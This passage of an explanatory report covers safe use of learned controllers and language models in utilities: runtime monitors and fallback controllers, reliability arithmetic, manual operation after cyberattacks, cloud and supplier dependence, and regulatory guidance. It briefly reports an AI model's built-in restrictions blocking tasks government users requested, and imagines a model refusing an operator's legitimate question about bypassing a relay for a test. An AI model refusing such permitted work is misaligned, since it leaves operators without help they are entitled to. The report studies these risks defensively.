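For the tank, an engineer can work out the recoverable states on paper. This is much harder for a plant with hundreds of interacting parts, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this difficulty as the main constraint on designing a safe switching rule. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the baseline controller from the current state at every step and check that the plant stays within its limits. Errors in the simulation matter more the longer it has to run.

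In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) go further and check the baseline controller's commands at run time too, so engineers don't have to verify that controller beforehand. They proved that this arrangement is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions among simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. A company could therefore use a good but unproven controller as its fallback.

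All these guarantees assume the model of the plant is right. If the tank's valve has corroded and needs 90 seconds to close, the figure of 0.15 is too low and the monitor will hand over too late. The guarantees also assume the monitor is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that safety holds only if the baseline and the monitor both execute in every control cycle, and that an operating system crash can stop them. This is a reason to run the baseline and the monitor on a separate device from the learned model, with a separate level sensor.

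### Handing over without a jolt

Most handovers happen outside emergencies, for example when an engineer wants to install a new version of the model or an operator doesn't like what the current one is doing. The new controller should then start from the current valve position.

Suppose the town is drawing 6 litres a second, the learned model holds the valve at 60 per cent, and the level is 1.95 metres. The PID loop last ran when the town drew 4 litres a second, so its integral term is still 40. The error of 0.05 metres adds 5, so the valve drops from 60 to 45 per cent at handover and the tank starts to drain. This is a nuisance in a water tank, but a change of 15 percentage points on a 500-megawatt generator would be 75 megawatts.

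The usual remedy is for the idle controller to keep adjusting its integral term to match the valve's true position:

integral term = actual output − proportional term − derivative term

With a steady level, this gives 60 − 5 − 0 = 55. The PID loop then starts at 60 per cent and moves the valve gradually from there, which engineers call bumpless transfer. A manual control also needs bumpless transfer, or the valve will jump to wherever an operator last left the dial.

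In an emergency, the same feature could cause the overflow that the handover is meant to prevent. At 2.8 metres the error is −0.8, so the proportional term is −80. If the learned model has left the valve fully open, the formula sets the integral term to 180 and the PID loop begins by holding the valve fully open. With the water level rising 5 millimetres a second, the tank overflows in 40 seconds. The monitor therefore has to signal to the baseline which kind of handover it is, because in an emergency the valve should start to close at once.

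Engineers must also decide when to return control to the learned model. If control returned as soon as the level dropped below 2.80 metres, the model might open the valve again, and the two controllers could alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve. The monitor could instead return control only after the level has stayed below 2.5 metres for ten minutes, or after a person has found out what went wrong.

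People may switch off a monitor that takes over too readily. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements, and this order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. In a separate study, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Plant operators could likewise ask to bypass a monitor that keeps interrupting a controller they trust.

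### Can a good record replace a fallback?

A company still has reason to pay for a second controller and a safety layer after its learned controller has worked for years. A short calculation shows that a clean record is weak evidence that the controller won't fail.

Assume that dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in n hours is then e^(−λn), the standard reliability formula in University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's. If λ is so high that a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance, the record is reasonable evidence against it. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so after n hours without a failure

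95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The model at Yokkaichi has run for about four years, or 35,000 hours, without a problem of its own. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 35,000 per hour, or about 9 failures per 100,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a failure every 16 months or so.

Engineers ask much more of equipment that protects people. Safety integrity levels set a maximum rate of dangerous failures for functions that operate continuously. The table gives how long a system would have to run without a dangerous failure to show by experience alone that it meets each level. It also includes commercial aviation's target for catastrophic failures for comparison.

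| Requirement | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Years without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 |
| Level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 |
| Level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 |
| Commercial aviation | 1 in 1 billion | 340,000 |

Four years is therefore about a ninth of the record that the lowest level would require. A single failure would increase the required record from 34 years to 54, because the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n.

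Pooling records from many sites helps less than it seems to. Thirty-four plants could collect 34 years of experience in one year, but only if they used the same model under similar conditions, and all of that experience would come from the same year's weather. Retraining is a bigger problem because if a model changes every day, each version has a record of at most 24 hours. A company can argue that the versions are similar, but that argument depends on the training process rather than the operating record.

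No one could show from a PID loop's record that it meets these levels either, but engineers can analyse its one equation, and a float switch is even easier to analyse. They can't analyse a neural network with millions of parameters this way, so it is more practical to make the plant's safety depend on something simpler.

An independent safety layer can reduce accidents without making the learned controller more reliable. If the controller fails dangerously 9 times in 100,000 hours and the safety layer fails to act 1 time in 100, accidents happen 9 times in 10 million hours, or about once in 127 years.

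The multiplication is valid only if the controller and the safety layer fail independently. If 5 per cent of the controller's failures come from a sensor that the safety layer also uses, the safety layer won't stop those failures. The accident rate becomes about six times as high, or one in 21 years. A company should make this calculation before it combines control and protection in one device to save money. For the same reason, Simplex software doesn't remove the need for a safety layer unless the software has its own sensor, processor and valve.

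### When people had to run the system by hand

Two cyberattacks show what manual operation involves. Both victims lost automation they used every day, though neither is known to have lost a learned controller.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also destroyed the converters that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't reclose the breakers from the control room. A flood of calls blocked one company's call centre for three hours.

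The Ukrainian power companies took SCADA offline and sent staff to the substations, who switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations and restored power to 80,000 customers in less than three and a half hours.

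More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations by hand. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for shifts, holidays and illness, so staffing 50 substations full-time would have taken about 250 people. The companies may have managed with fewer by staffing only some sites, but then a fault at an unstaffed site would have had to wait for someone to drive there.

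It helped that the breakers still had manual controls and that the staff knew how to use them. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, add that the day was unusually mild for December and that people in the region were used to power cuts. SANS praised the response but warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually.

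The physical system also made the job easier. A closed breaker stays closed without any instructions, so once the staff had closed the breakers, they could leave most of them alone until something else happened. SANS's analyst had seen many companies lose SCADA for a time without losing power. By contrast, the valves at Yokkaichi needed a decision every 15 minutes when people ran them, so two months of manual operation there would require about 5,800 decisions.

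*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), draws lessons that apply to any loss of automation. Companies should work out how many spare control devices they would need, rehearse isolating their systems, and be able to run parts of the network separately while they repair the rest.

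The second case is Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. On 19 March 2019, ransomware encrypted computers across the company. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into window frames and other shapes did worse because its plants relied on computers for their orders and production data. Its output was about half the normal level some days later, and 70 to 80 per cent in most units after a week. Staff worked from paper, and some retired workers who remembered the older methods came back to help. The company put the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner, or about $65 million to $75 million.

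A company that plans to run its machines by hand may overlook the other software those machines depend on. A waterworks could have a working handwheel on every dosing valve, but its operators might still not know how much chemical to add if the server that calculates the dose is down. A printed table of doses for different flows and water conditions would give them a backup at almost no cost.

The retired workers could help because some of them were still alive, healthy and living nearby. A plant whose learned controller has run for 20 years may have no such workers left to call.

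### How fallbacks decay

Companies usually lose a fallback through separate changes that each save money and seem harmless while the AI works, and rarely by deciding to give it up.

The old controller goes out of tune if the equipment changes and nobody retunes it. Suppose the water company replaces the tank's inlet valve with one that lets in 20 litres a second. Engineers retrain the learned model but leave the idle PID loop as it was. Each percentage point of valve opening now lets in twice as much water, which has the same effect as doubling all three of the loop's gains. A loop that used to be steady may start to swing, and the operators won't find out until they switch to it.

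Plants lose their physical controls as local panels break, because replacing a panel with a touchscreen on the plant network is cheaper than repairing its gauges and switches. The touchscreen does everything the panel did, but it stops working when the network fails.

Sites lose the staff they would need for manual operation. Suppose a company has ten pumping stations, 30 minutes' drive apart, and a technician needs 20 minutes to switch one to manual. Five technicians can switch all ten in 100 minutes. If the company has since cut the team to two because the AI reduced the number of visits needed, the job takes 250 minutes. The written procedure is the same, but some of the tanks may be empty before anyone arrives.

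An optimiser can use up spare capacity too. Suppose a grid company with a better forecast has cut its reserve from 2,000 to 1,000 megawatts. Going back to the old forecast would require 2,000 megawatts again. The old software may be ready to run within minutes, but the power stations that supplied the other 1,000 megawatts may have closed for lack of income. If so, the company can no longer fully fall back on the old forecast.

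A utility can slow this decay by listing what each fallback depends on, including valves, panels, the number of technicians and megawatts of power. Anyone who wants to change an item then has to show that the fallback still works or name a replacement. CISA and its partners recommend adding the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system to the company's existing safety and incident procedures. They also recommend setting performance and safety thresholds below which the plant goes back to its non-AI system, so that operators don't have to argue about whether to switch during an incident.

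### Testing a fallback without endangering supply

A list can go out of date, so a company also has to test. It can do much of the testing without affecting the supply, starting with the safest tests.

The old controller can run all the time with its output disconnected. Engineers feed it live readings and compare the valve opening it calculates with the actual one. This shows that the controller is on and receiving sensible data, but not how well it would run the tank, because its output doesn't affect the level. To test that, engineers can connect the real control device to a simulated tank and simulate a stuck sensor, a slow valve or a sudden fire.

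The monitor needs its own test. While the valve's motor is disconnected or the inlet is isolated for maintenance, a technician can feed the monitor a false level of 2.80 metres and time how long the command to close takes. Later, the technician can move the real valve by a tenth of its range and back. This hardly changes the flow and shows whether the valve has seized, but it doesn't reveal a valve that sticks near the closed position.

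Only a real handover tests everything together. The company can choose a quiet period, keep the tank level well within its limits, post someone at the inlet, and switch one tank at a time while the others stay as they are. It should decide beforehand at what level it will stop the test. Companies can test manual operation on site similarly by having crews operate a breaker by hand when its line is already out of service for repairs.

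How often to do this depends on how fast hidden faults appear. For a device that stands idle, the share of time during which it is broken without anyone knowing is approximately

test interval ÷ (2 × average time to a hidden fault)

If a standby controller develops such a fault once in ten years on average, it will be broken about 5 per cent of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4 per cent with monthly tests. If nobody tests it for ten years, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will have failed by the end. A fixed algorithm that runs the plant every second day, as in the cooling experiments, is in regular use rather than on standby.

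Tests find faults, but they can't prove that a fallback is highly reliable, because the 3/n rule applies to them too. Twelve successful monthly handovers are consistent with a fallback that fails about one time in five. A company would need about 300 successes in a row, or 25 years of monthly tests, to show that the fallback works at least 99 times in 100. The rest of its confidence has to come from analysis, which is possible only if it has kept the fallback simple enough for an engineer to check.

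## Whom does a utility come to depend on?

When a programmable logic controller at a waterworks breaks down, a technician can fit a spare, load the saved program and regain control of the tank the same day. If the waterworks uses a language model in a distant data centre and the data centre fails, nobody on the staff can repair it. A utility generally depends more on outsiders with each step of automation, but it may be able to replace a language model faster than a learned controller.

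### What outsiders can withdraw, change or charge more for

The supplier of a fixed controller can stop making spare parts, end support or raise the price of both. The controller keeps running, so the utility usually has time to find a replacement. The utility's own neglect can be a bigger danger than the supplier. In November 2026, a nationwide ground stop in the United States delayed more than 10,000 flights. Old technology at the Federal Aviation Administration caused it, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026), and officials saw no link to a large Microsoft outage earlier that week. Owning a system protects an organisation from some of its suppliers' mistakes, but the organisation still has to maintain the system.

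A learned forecasting model also needs live data and retraining. If a weather service cuts off the satellite images used in a solar forecast, the forecast gets worse within hours. If the developer stops retraining the model, it may stay accurate for months and then become less accurate as households add solar panels. The utility can hire another developer, but a new model needs a trial. The trial of NESO's reserve model was to last up to a year.

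A learned controller probably takes the longest to replace. At Yokkaichi, the model first set the valves itself 17 months after the project began. A new supplier might be faster, because it could use the plant's records and would know that the task was possible. It would still have to train a model and let operators compare the model's choices with their own, and the operators would have to set two valves by hand in the meantime.

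A utility that uses a language-model assistant may depend on several companies. It buys the assistant from a software company, which may rent the model from an AI laboratory. The laboratory may run the model in a cloud company's data centres. Any of these companies can raise its prices or end its service. The laboratory can also retire a version of the model, change the terms of use, or train the next version to refuse more requests. An operator who asks how to bypass a relay for a test might then be refused, because a saboteur could ask the same question.

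The assistant's software exchanges text with the model, so engineers can often connect it to another laboratory's model within days. Testing the new model takes longer, and so does replacing what the software company built around the old one, such as the document search and the links to grid data. CAISO's outage agents were still in a pilot several months after operators began testing them.

The times in this table are rough estimates based on these cases.

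| Step | What the utility still has if the supplier leaves | What outsiders control | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed algorithm | The controller and its program | Spare parts, support | Hours with a spare, months for a new type |
| Advice from a learned model | The model, if it runs on site, until it drifts | Live data, retraining | Up to a year, including a trial |
| Learned controller | The model, if it runs on site, until the plant changes | Retraining, specialist support | A year or more |
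| Language model or agent | Its own documents, and any logs it has copied | The model, computing, price, terms of use | Days to connect another model, months to test it and rebuild the rest |

The cost of leaving a supplier also affects how much that supplier can charge. Suppose a learned controller costs $100,000 a year, and moving to a rival with the same fee would cost $300,000 in training and testing. Spread over a five-year contract, the move would cost $60,000 a year. The current supplier could raise its fee to almost $160,000 before the utility would save money by leaving.

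### AI needs the grid that it helps to run

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that critical infrastructure and AI depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications, and it needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. Investors are concentrating hundreds of billions of dollars in a handful of AI companies, so many sectors may come to rely on the same few suppliers. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

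The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. It recommends that federal and state governments, as well as companies, apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure. It argues that they should act now because the current surge of investment can cover the cost of added resilience, and because changes will become much more expensive once infrastructure has been built around the models.

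In most control rooms today, learned models and language models mainly advise, and staff can still work without them, so "essential" overstates their role. The argument about timing is stronger, because a contract with an AI supplier cannot bring back spare power stations that closed because a better forecast allowed a smaller reserve.

The two-way dependence matters most during a blackout. Suppose a grid company uses a hosted assistant to find restoration procedures. The data centre has diesel for 24 hours, but the telecommunications sites between it and the control room have batteries for only eight. After eight hours the assistant is still running, but the control room can't reach it. Telecommunications can also fail when there is no blackout. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a lesson for grid companies about a telecommunications loss caused by poor oversight of a contractor.

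Data centres can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused about 1,500 megawatts of load to disconnect at once, according to the American Public Power Association. The customers' own equipment disconnected the load, which grid operators had not expected. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns that data centres and cryptocurrency mines can disconnect large amounts of load even when protective equipment clears a fault normally.

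The inertia formula for a sudden loss of generation can also roughly estimate the effect of losing load, except that the frequency rises instead of falling. On an isolated 60-hertz grid with 50,000 megawatts running and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, losing 1,500 megawatts of load would initially raise the frequency by about 0.2 hertz a second. Data centres usually switch to backup power when they disconnect, so their models would probably keep running while grid operators dealt with the surplus power.

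The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure in its own right, with CISA leading its cybersecurity. The group argues that one attack on AI systems could cascade across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Designation would bring federal resources, but utilities would still depend on the same few companies.

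### Twenty utilities and one model

Suppose 20 utilities each use a model that fails in a given hour with a probability of 1 per cent. If the models fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same hour is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities out of 20. Nearly all of the sum comes from k = 10. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten utilities, the chance that a particular ten all fail is 10⁻²⁰, and the chance that the other ten all work is about 0.90. Together with the small remaining terms, this gives about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one such hour in 68 billion years.

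If all 20 instead share one model that always fails for everyone at once, the chance is 1 per cent, or about 88 hours a year.

Each utility has about 88 hours of failure a year in both cases, so it can't tell from its own experience how many others would fail with it, and it has little reason to pay more for a model that fails at different times from its neighbours' models. A regulator, or a supplier that knows its whole customer list, is better placed to see the problem.

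Real cases fall between these extremes. Engineers often describe them by the share of failures that have a common cause. If that share is 10 per cent, each model still fails 1 per cent of the time, but one in ten of its failures affects all 20 utilities.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of ten or more failing together | How often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | One hour in 68 billion years |
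| 1% | 0.01% | About 53 minutes a year |
| 10% | 0.1% | About 9 hours a year |
| All | 1% | About 88 hours a year |

If even a small share of failures have a common cause, a calculation that assumes failures are independent is useless. Utilities that buy different models can still share a cloud region, a weather service or a telecommunications network. Developers may also have trained the models on the same years of data, so that every model does badly in the same unfamiliar weather.

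Utilities that use the same model can also fail at different times, because they give it different data, install updates on different days and place different limits on it. An error that appears only with an unusual arrangement of lines affects only the utility with that arrangement. A cloud outage is much more likely to affect all the utilities in the same hour.

Forecast errors show why this matters to a grid even when no model stops working. Suppose 20 grid companies plan to help one another with reserve, and each has a typical forecast error of 300 megawatts. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' errors, the typical error of the combined forecast is

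300 × √(20 × (1 + 19ρ))

If 20 companies each have a typical forecast error of 300 megawatts, their combined error is typically about 1,340 megawatts when the errors are independent, because many of them cancel. It rises to about 2,940 megawatts if the errors have a correlation of 0.2, and to 6,000 if they are identical. A reserve that was ample for 20 separate forecasts could be far too small if the companies all bought the same one. Each company would still see a typical error of 300 megawatts in its own forecast.

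### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and receives updates from the company's cloud. The software doesn't control plants, but as with a hosted model, the supplier can change many organisations' systems at once.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update for Windows computers with a logic error that made them crash, according to the company's explanation quoted in *Holding Statement* (2024), a notice to customers from GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, and computers that checked for updates after that were safe, according to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. By then about 8.5 million devices had the fault, which *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) puts at less than 1 per cent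 of all Windows devices.

Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them one by one. CIS's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* reports that Oklahoma had restored 819 servers and fixed 10,000 other devices by the end of the first week. Several states had their core operations back within 24 hours.

Airlines and emergency services were among the worst affected. Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights. Emergency dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland had to write down callers' details by hand, and some emergency call systems in Alaska and Ohio failed completely. Some hospitals were barely affected, while others delayed or cancelled procedures, according to the American Hospital Association (2024).

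Power kept flowing that day. The grid operators for Texas, California, New York, the Midwest and the central states all said the grid was unaffected, according to Public Power Current. ISO New England temporarily lost some internal systems, but its power system stayed reliable. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) found no physical effect at any electric utility and few effects on office computing, although the loss of cloud services caused some trouble. *Understanding CrowdStrike & Other Security Threats to the Energy Industry*, Stahl's presentation from the utility Avangrid, also reports no impact on energy delivery across the sector, only some disruption to customer support. Cho and colleagues' early list of affected critical sectors includes neither energy nor water.

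One explanation is that grid control rooms don't let suppliers install updates automatically. Energy Central's *Did NERC CIP compliance protect utilities from the CrowdStrike update?* is by a consultant who at first gave NERC's security standards no credit. A former auditor then pointed out that they require larger control centres to have a process for testing this kind of update before installing it. The consultant doubts that any utility had time to run the test, but the delay was enough to avoid the bad update, which was withdrawn within 78 minutes. Control centres also have full backups and practise switching to them every year, so even a crash would probably not have cut off customers.

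This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one consultant's reasoning. Some control rooms may have been unaffected because they didn't run CrowdStrike's software on Windows. The protection also wouldn't cover a model on a supplier's servers, because the supplier can change that model without installing anything at the utility.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a failure that began in its own automation. Other software finds DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database service, by looking up its address. One program regularly writes a new plan for these addresses, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened in its Northern Virginia region late on 19 October, Pacific time:

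1. One of the three copies checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. A second copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The first copy finally acted on its outdated check and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted old plans as part of a routine clean-up, including the old plan that was now in use. This removed every address for the service in that region.

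The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand. They restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that starts new servers had built up more work than it could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from that.

Servers that were already running stayed up, so a utility's forecasting tool on one of them could have kept working unless it needed DynamoDB or had to start another server that morning. Some customers in other regions couldn't sign in, and for almost three hours customers couldn't open or update support requests. A utility whose emergency plan relied on the supplier's help desk would have lost that help at the same time as the service.

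Michigan Public (2025) lists United Airlines' website, payment firms and the companies that run ChatGPT and Perplexity among those affected by the AWS outage. TechInformed adds Delta Air Lines and Britain's tax authority. AWS's summary lists the services that failed but not the customers that used them, so it doesn't show whether any power or water company lost access to a tool.

A utility that never had a contract with AWS could still have been affected through its AI supplier. The same can happen with other clouds. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that a Microsoft outage in November affected police departments, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic. Haranas attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not to cyberattacks.

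### The US government and Anthropic

A supplier can also become unavailable while all its servers are working. Anthropic's contract terms barred the US Defense Department from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

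The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different legal rules, and two courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law on supply-chain security and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

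The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. It also found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter the model to prevent uses the department considered authorised. A utility could have the same worry about any supplier that can change a model after the sale. Running a fixed copy on the customer's own computers would reduce that worry but would also leave the supplier less able to enforce its terms.

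The designation applies to defence work and does not bar power or water companies in general from using Claude. A utility that supplies a military base might need a lawyer to tell it whether its contract brings it under the designation. The two rulings came about four weeks apart, but replacing a learned controller could take a year, so a utility in a similar dispute would have to start looking for a replacement before it knew whether it needed one.

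### Running an open-weight model on site

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so a utility can download them and run the model on its own computers. The model then works without an internet connection, and nobody outside the utility can change it, withdraw it or raise its price.

A utility that chooses an open-weight model may give up some performance. In the PowerDAG tests on distribution grids, GPT-5.5 failed about 3 of the 150 queries on the first attempt, and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B failed about 10. That difference may not matter much for looking up procedures. The gap between GPT-5.5 and an open-weight Qwen model was wider in the search for dangerous pairs of outages, but a simple rule beat both, so paying for the stronger model would not have been the best choice.

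Open weights also create a dependence. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). The chairs say companies adopt these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

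The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, so it is not evidence that utilities have built Chinese models into their operations. But if Congress or a regulator adopted the recommendation, a utility that had built one in would have to remove it, even if it was working well on the utility's own computers. The model's developer would also still decide whether to publish a better version. A utility can limit the damage by keeping its documents, tools and test questions separate from the model, so that it can replace the model.

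If all 20 utilities download the same open model, they will share any mistakes it makes on unfamiliar problems, but they won't suffer the same cloud outage or receive the same faulty update in the same hour.

### Second suppliers

A second supplier helps most when it has little in common with the first. Suppose two hosted services are each available 99.5 per cent of the time, so each is down for about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's outages come from a cloud that both use, this overlap rises to about four and a half hours. The Microsoft outage would have affected both suppliers of a utility that used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as backups for each other.

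McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025) describes a construction company, McKenney's, that was unharmed by the AWS outage because it had spread its systems across several clouds. The piece calls this an expensive insurance policy that most businesses can't afford. Besides paying for a second subscription, a business needs staff to test both services after every change and know how they differ. For a small waterworks, a printed procedure or the old fixed algorithm may be a cheaper backup than another AI company.

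### Frozen versions and staged updates

A utility that freezes a model at a tested version avoids unannounced changes, though for a rented model it needs the supplier's agreement. How long this is safe depends on what the model does. A language model that looks up procedures can stay the same for a long time if the utility keeps the documents current. A model that forecasts demand will become less accurate as demand patterns change, and frozen security software won't recognise new attacks.

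Staged updates are a compromise. If a supplier sends a new version to one utility on Monday, four on Wednesday and the other fifteen a week later, an error that appears within a day reaches one utility instead of 20. CrowdStrike adopted staggered releases after July 2024 and gave customers more control over when they receive updates, according to MCNC, a network provider in North Carolina. Staging works well for a crash, but it wouldn't catch a forecasting error that appears only in a cold winter if all 20 utilities had installed the update by June.

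### Contracts and people

A contract can require advance notice of changes, a price limit, access to old versions for investigations, and continued service for a period after either side ends the agreement. That period should be at least as long as it would take to replace the system. For a learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi, 30 days' notice would help little.

Contracts are much weaker protection during an outage. If a utility pays $10,000 a month for a hosted model and the supplier owes it a tenth of that for a bad month, the utility gets back $1,000, which might not cover the extra staff it called in on the first night. A contract also can't override a government ban. Avangrid therefore combines contract riders with other measures. Stahl lists testing OT software in a separate environment, finding alternative suppliers, rehearsing incident plans and asking who supplies the supplier,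 down to the third tier.

These remedies work only if people at the utility understand the system well enough to carry them out. Someone has to run the test questions on a new version, judge whether a second model is good enough, or restart the on-site server at night. Hiring a contractor for this work adds another company to depend on and oversee. JD Supra's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* reports that staff of the US energy regulator found some grid companies were not properly overseeing the outside firms that did their compliance work.

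Small utilities can't all employ AI specialists. If 20 of them shared a team of four at $200,000 a person, each would pay $40,000 a year. The team could test new versions of the model for everyone and negotiate with suppliers from a stronger position than any one utility. But four people couldn't help everyone at once in an outage that affected all 20, so every utility would still need someone on staff who could recognise when the model was wrong, switch it off and run the plant without it.

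## How much authority do rules and guidance allow an AI system?

Few rules explicitly address whether an AI system may move a valve or open a circuit breaker without human approval, so utilities have to work out much of the answer themselves. Some rules cover control room staff, and others cover equipment that protects health and safety. The most detailed official advice on AI in plants is voluntary.

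### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries (the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) wrote the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA published in December 2025. They state that following it is voluntary.

The guidance advises a company to ask first whether an established tool would meet its needs. In its fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets beforehand: 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and false alarms rare enough that operators don't tire of them. If the system misses these targets, the company has an objective reason to reject it.

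The agencies recommend that companies "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop. They distinguish passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the company's usual process for approving changes, from active ones, which influence control directly. With an active system, a problem can grow before operators know about it. The agencies therefore suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the state of the plant. For example, a learned controller on the town's water tank could run alone between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and wait for an operator if the level left that range or two level sensors disagreed.

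The agencies' advice to "limit" active control permits some of it, but they don't say how much is too much. The owner of the Yokkaichi column could reasonably argue that its safeguards satisfy this advice, even though the model sets the valves without approval. A company with much weaker protections could make the same argument. In its summary, NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, asks more narrowly for a human in the loop in "critical decisions".

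The agencies are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. This still allows operators to use them to summarise alarms or search procedures. It is less clear whether checking outage requests, as Genie does at CAISO, counts as a safety decision.

The agencies let each company choose the thresholds for returning to its non-AI system. They recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses, and to respond if an output is wrong. They add that staying in the loop keeps people trained for emergencies. Logs should record an AI system's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them apart from an operator's.

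The agencies want companies to demand several things from vendors:

- details of any AI in a product, and where its models run
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including for training
- an answer on whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection
- conditions under which AI features can be switched off, with the operator in control of the switch

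The last two terms would help most in a failure because they preserve a fallback that doesn't depend on the vendor. But a small waterworks cannot insist on these terms if only one vendor supports its equipment.

The agencies acknowledge that the standards behind their advice are incomplete. Current international AI standards mostly address office computing, AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that plants require, and nobody knows yet whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

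### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is binding, and its main duties for infrastructure apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission says these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants, although AI in their machinery can be high-risk under separate product rules.

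The answer then depends on the definition of a safety component, which the EU changed in July 2026. The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes these as two separate routes, one based on the component's purpose and the other on the consequences of its failure. A system can therefore qualify by the second route even if nobody intended it to serve a safety function.

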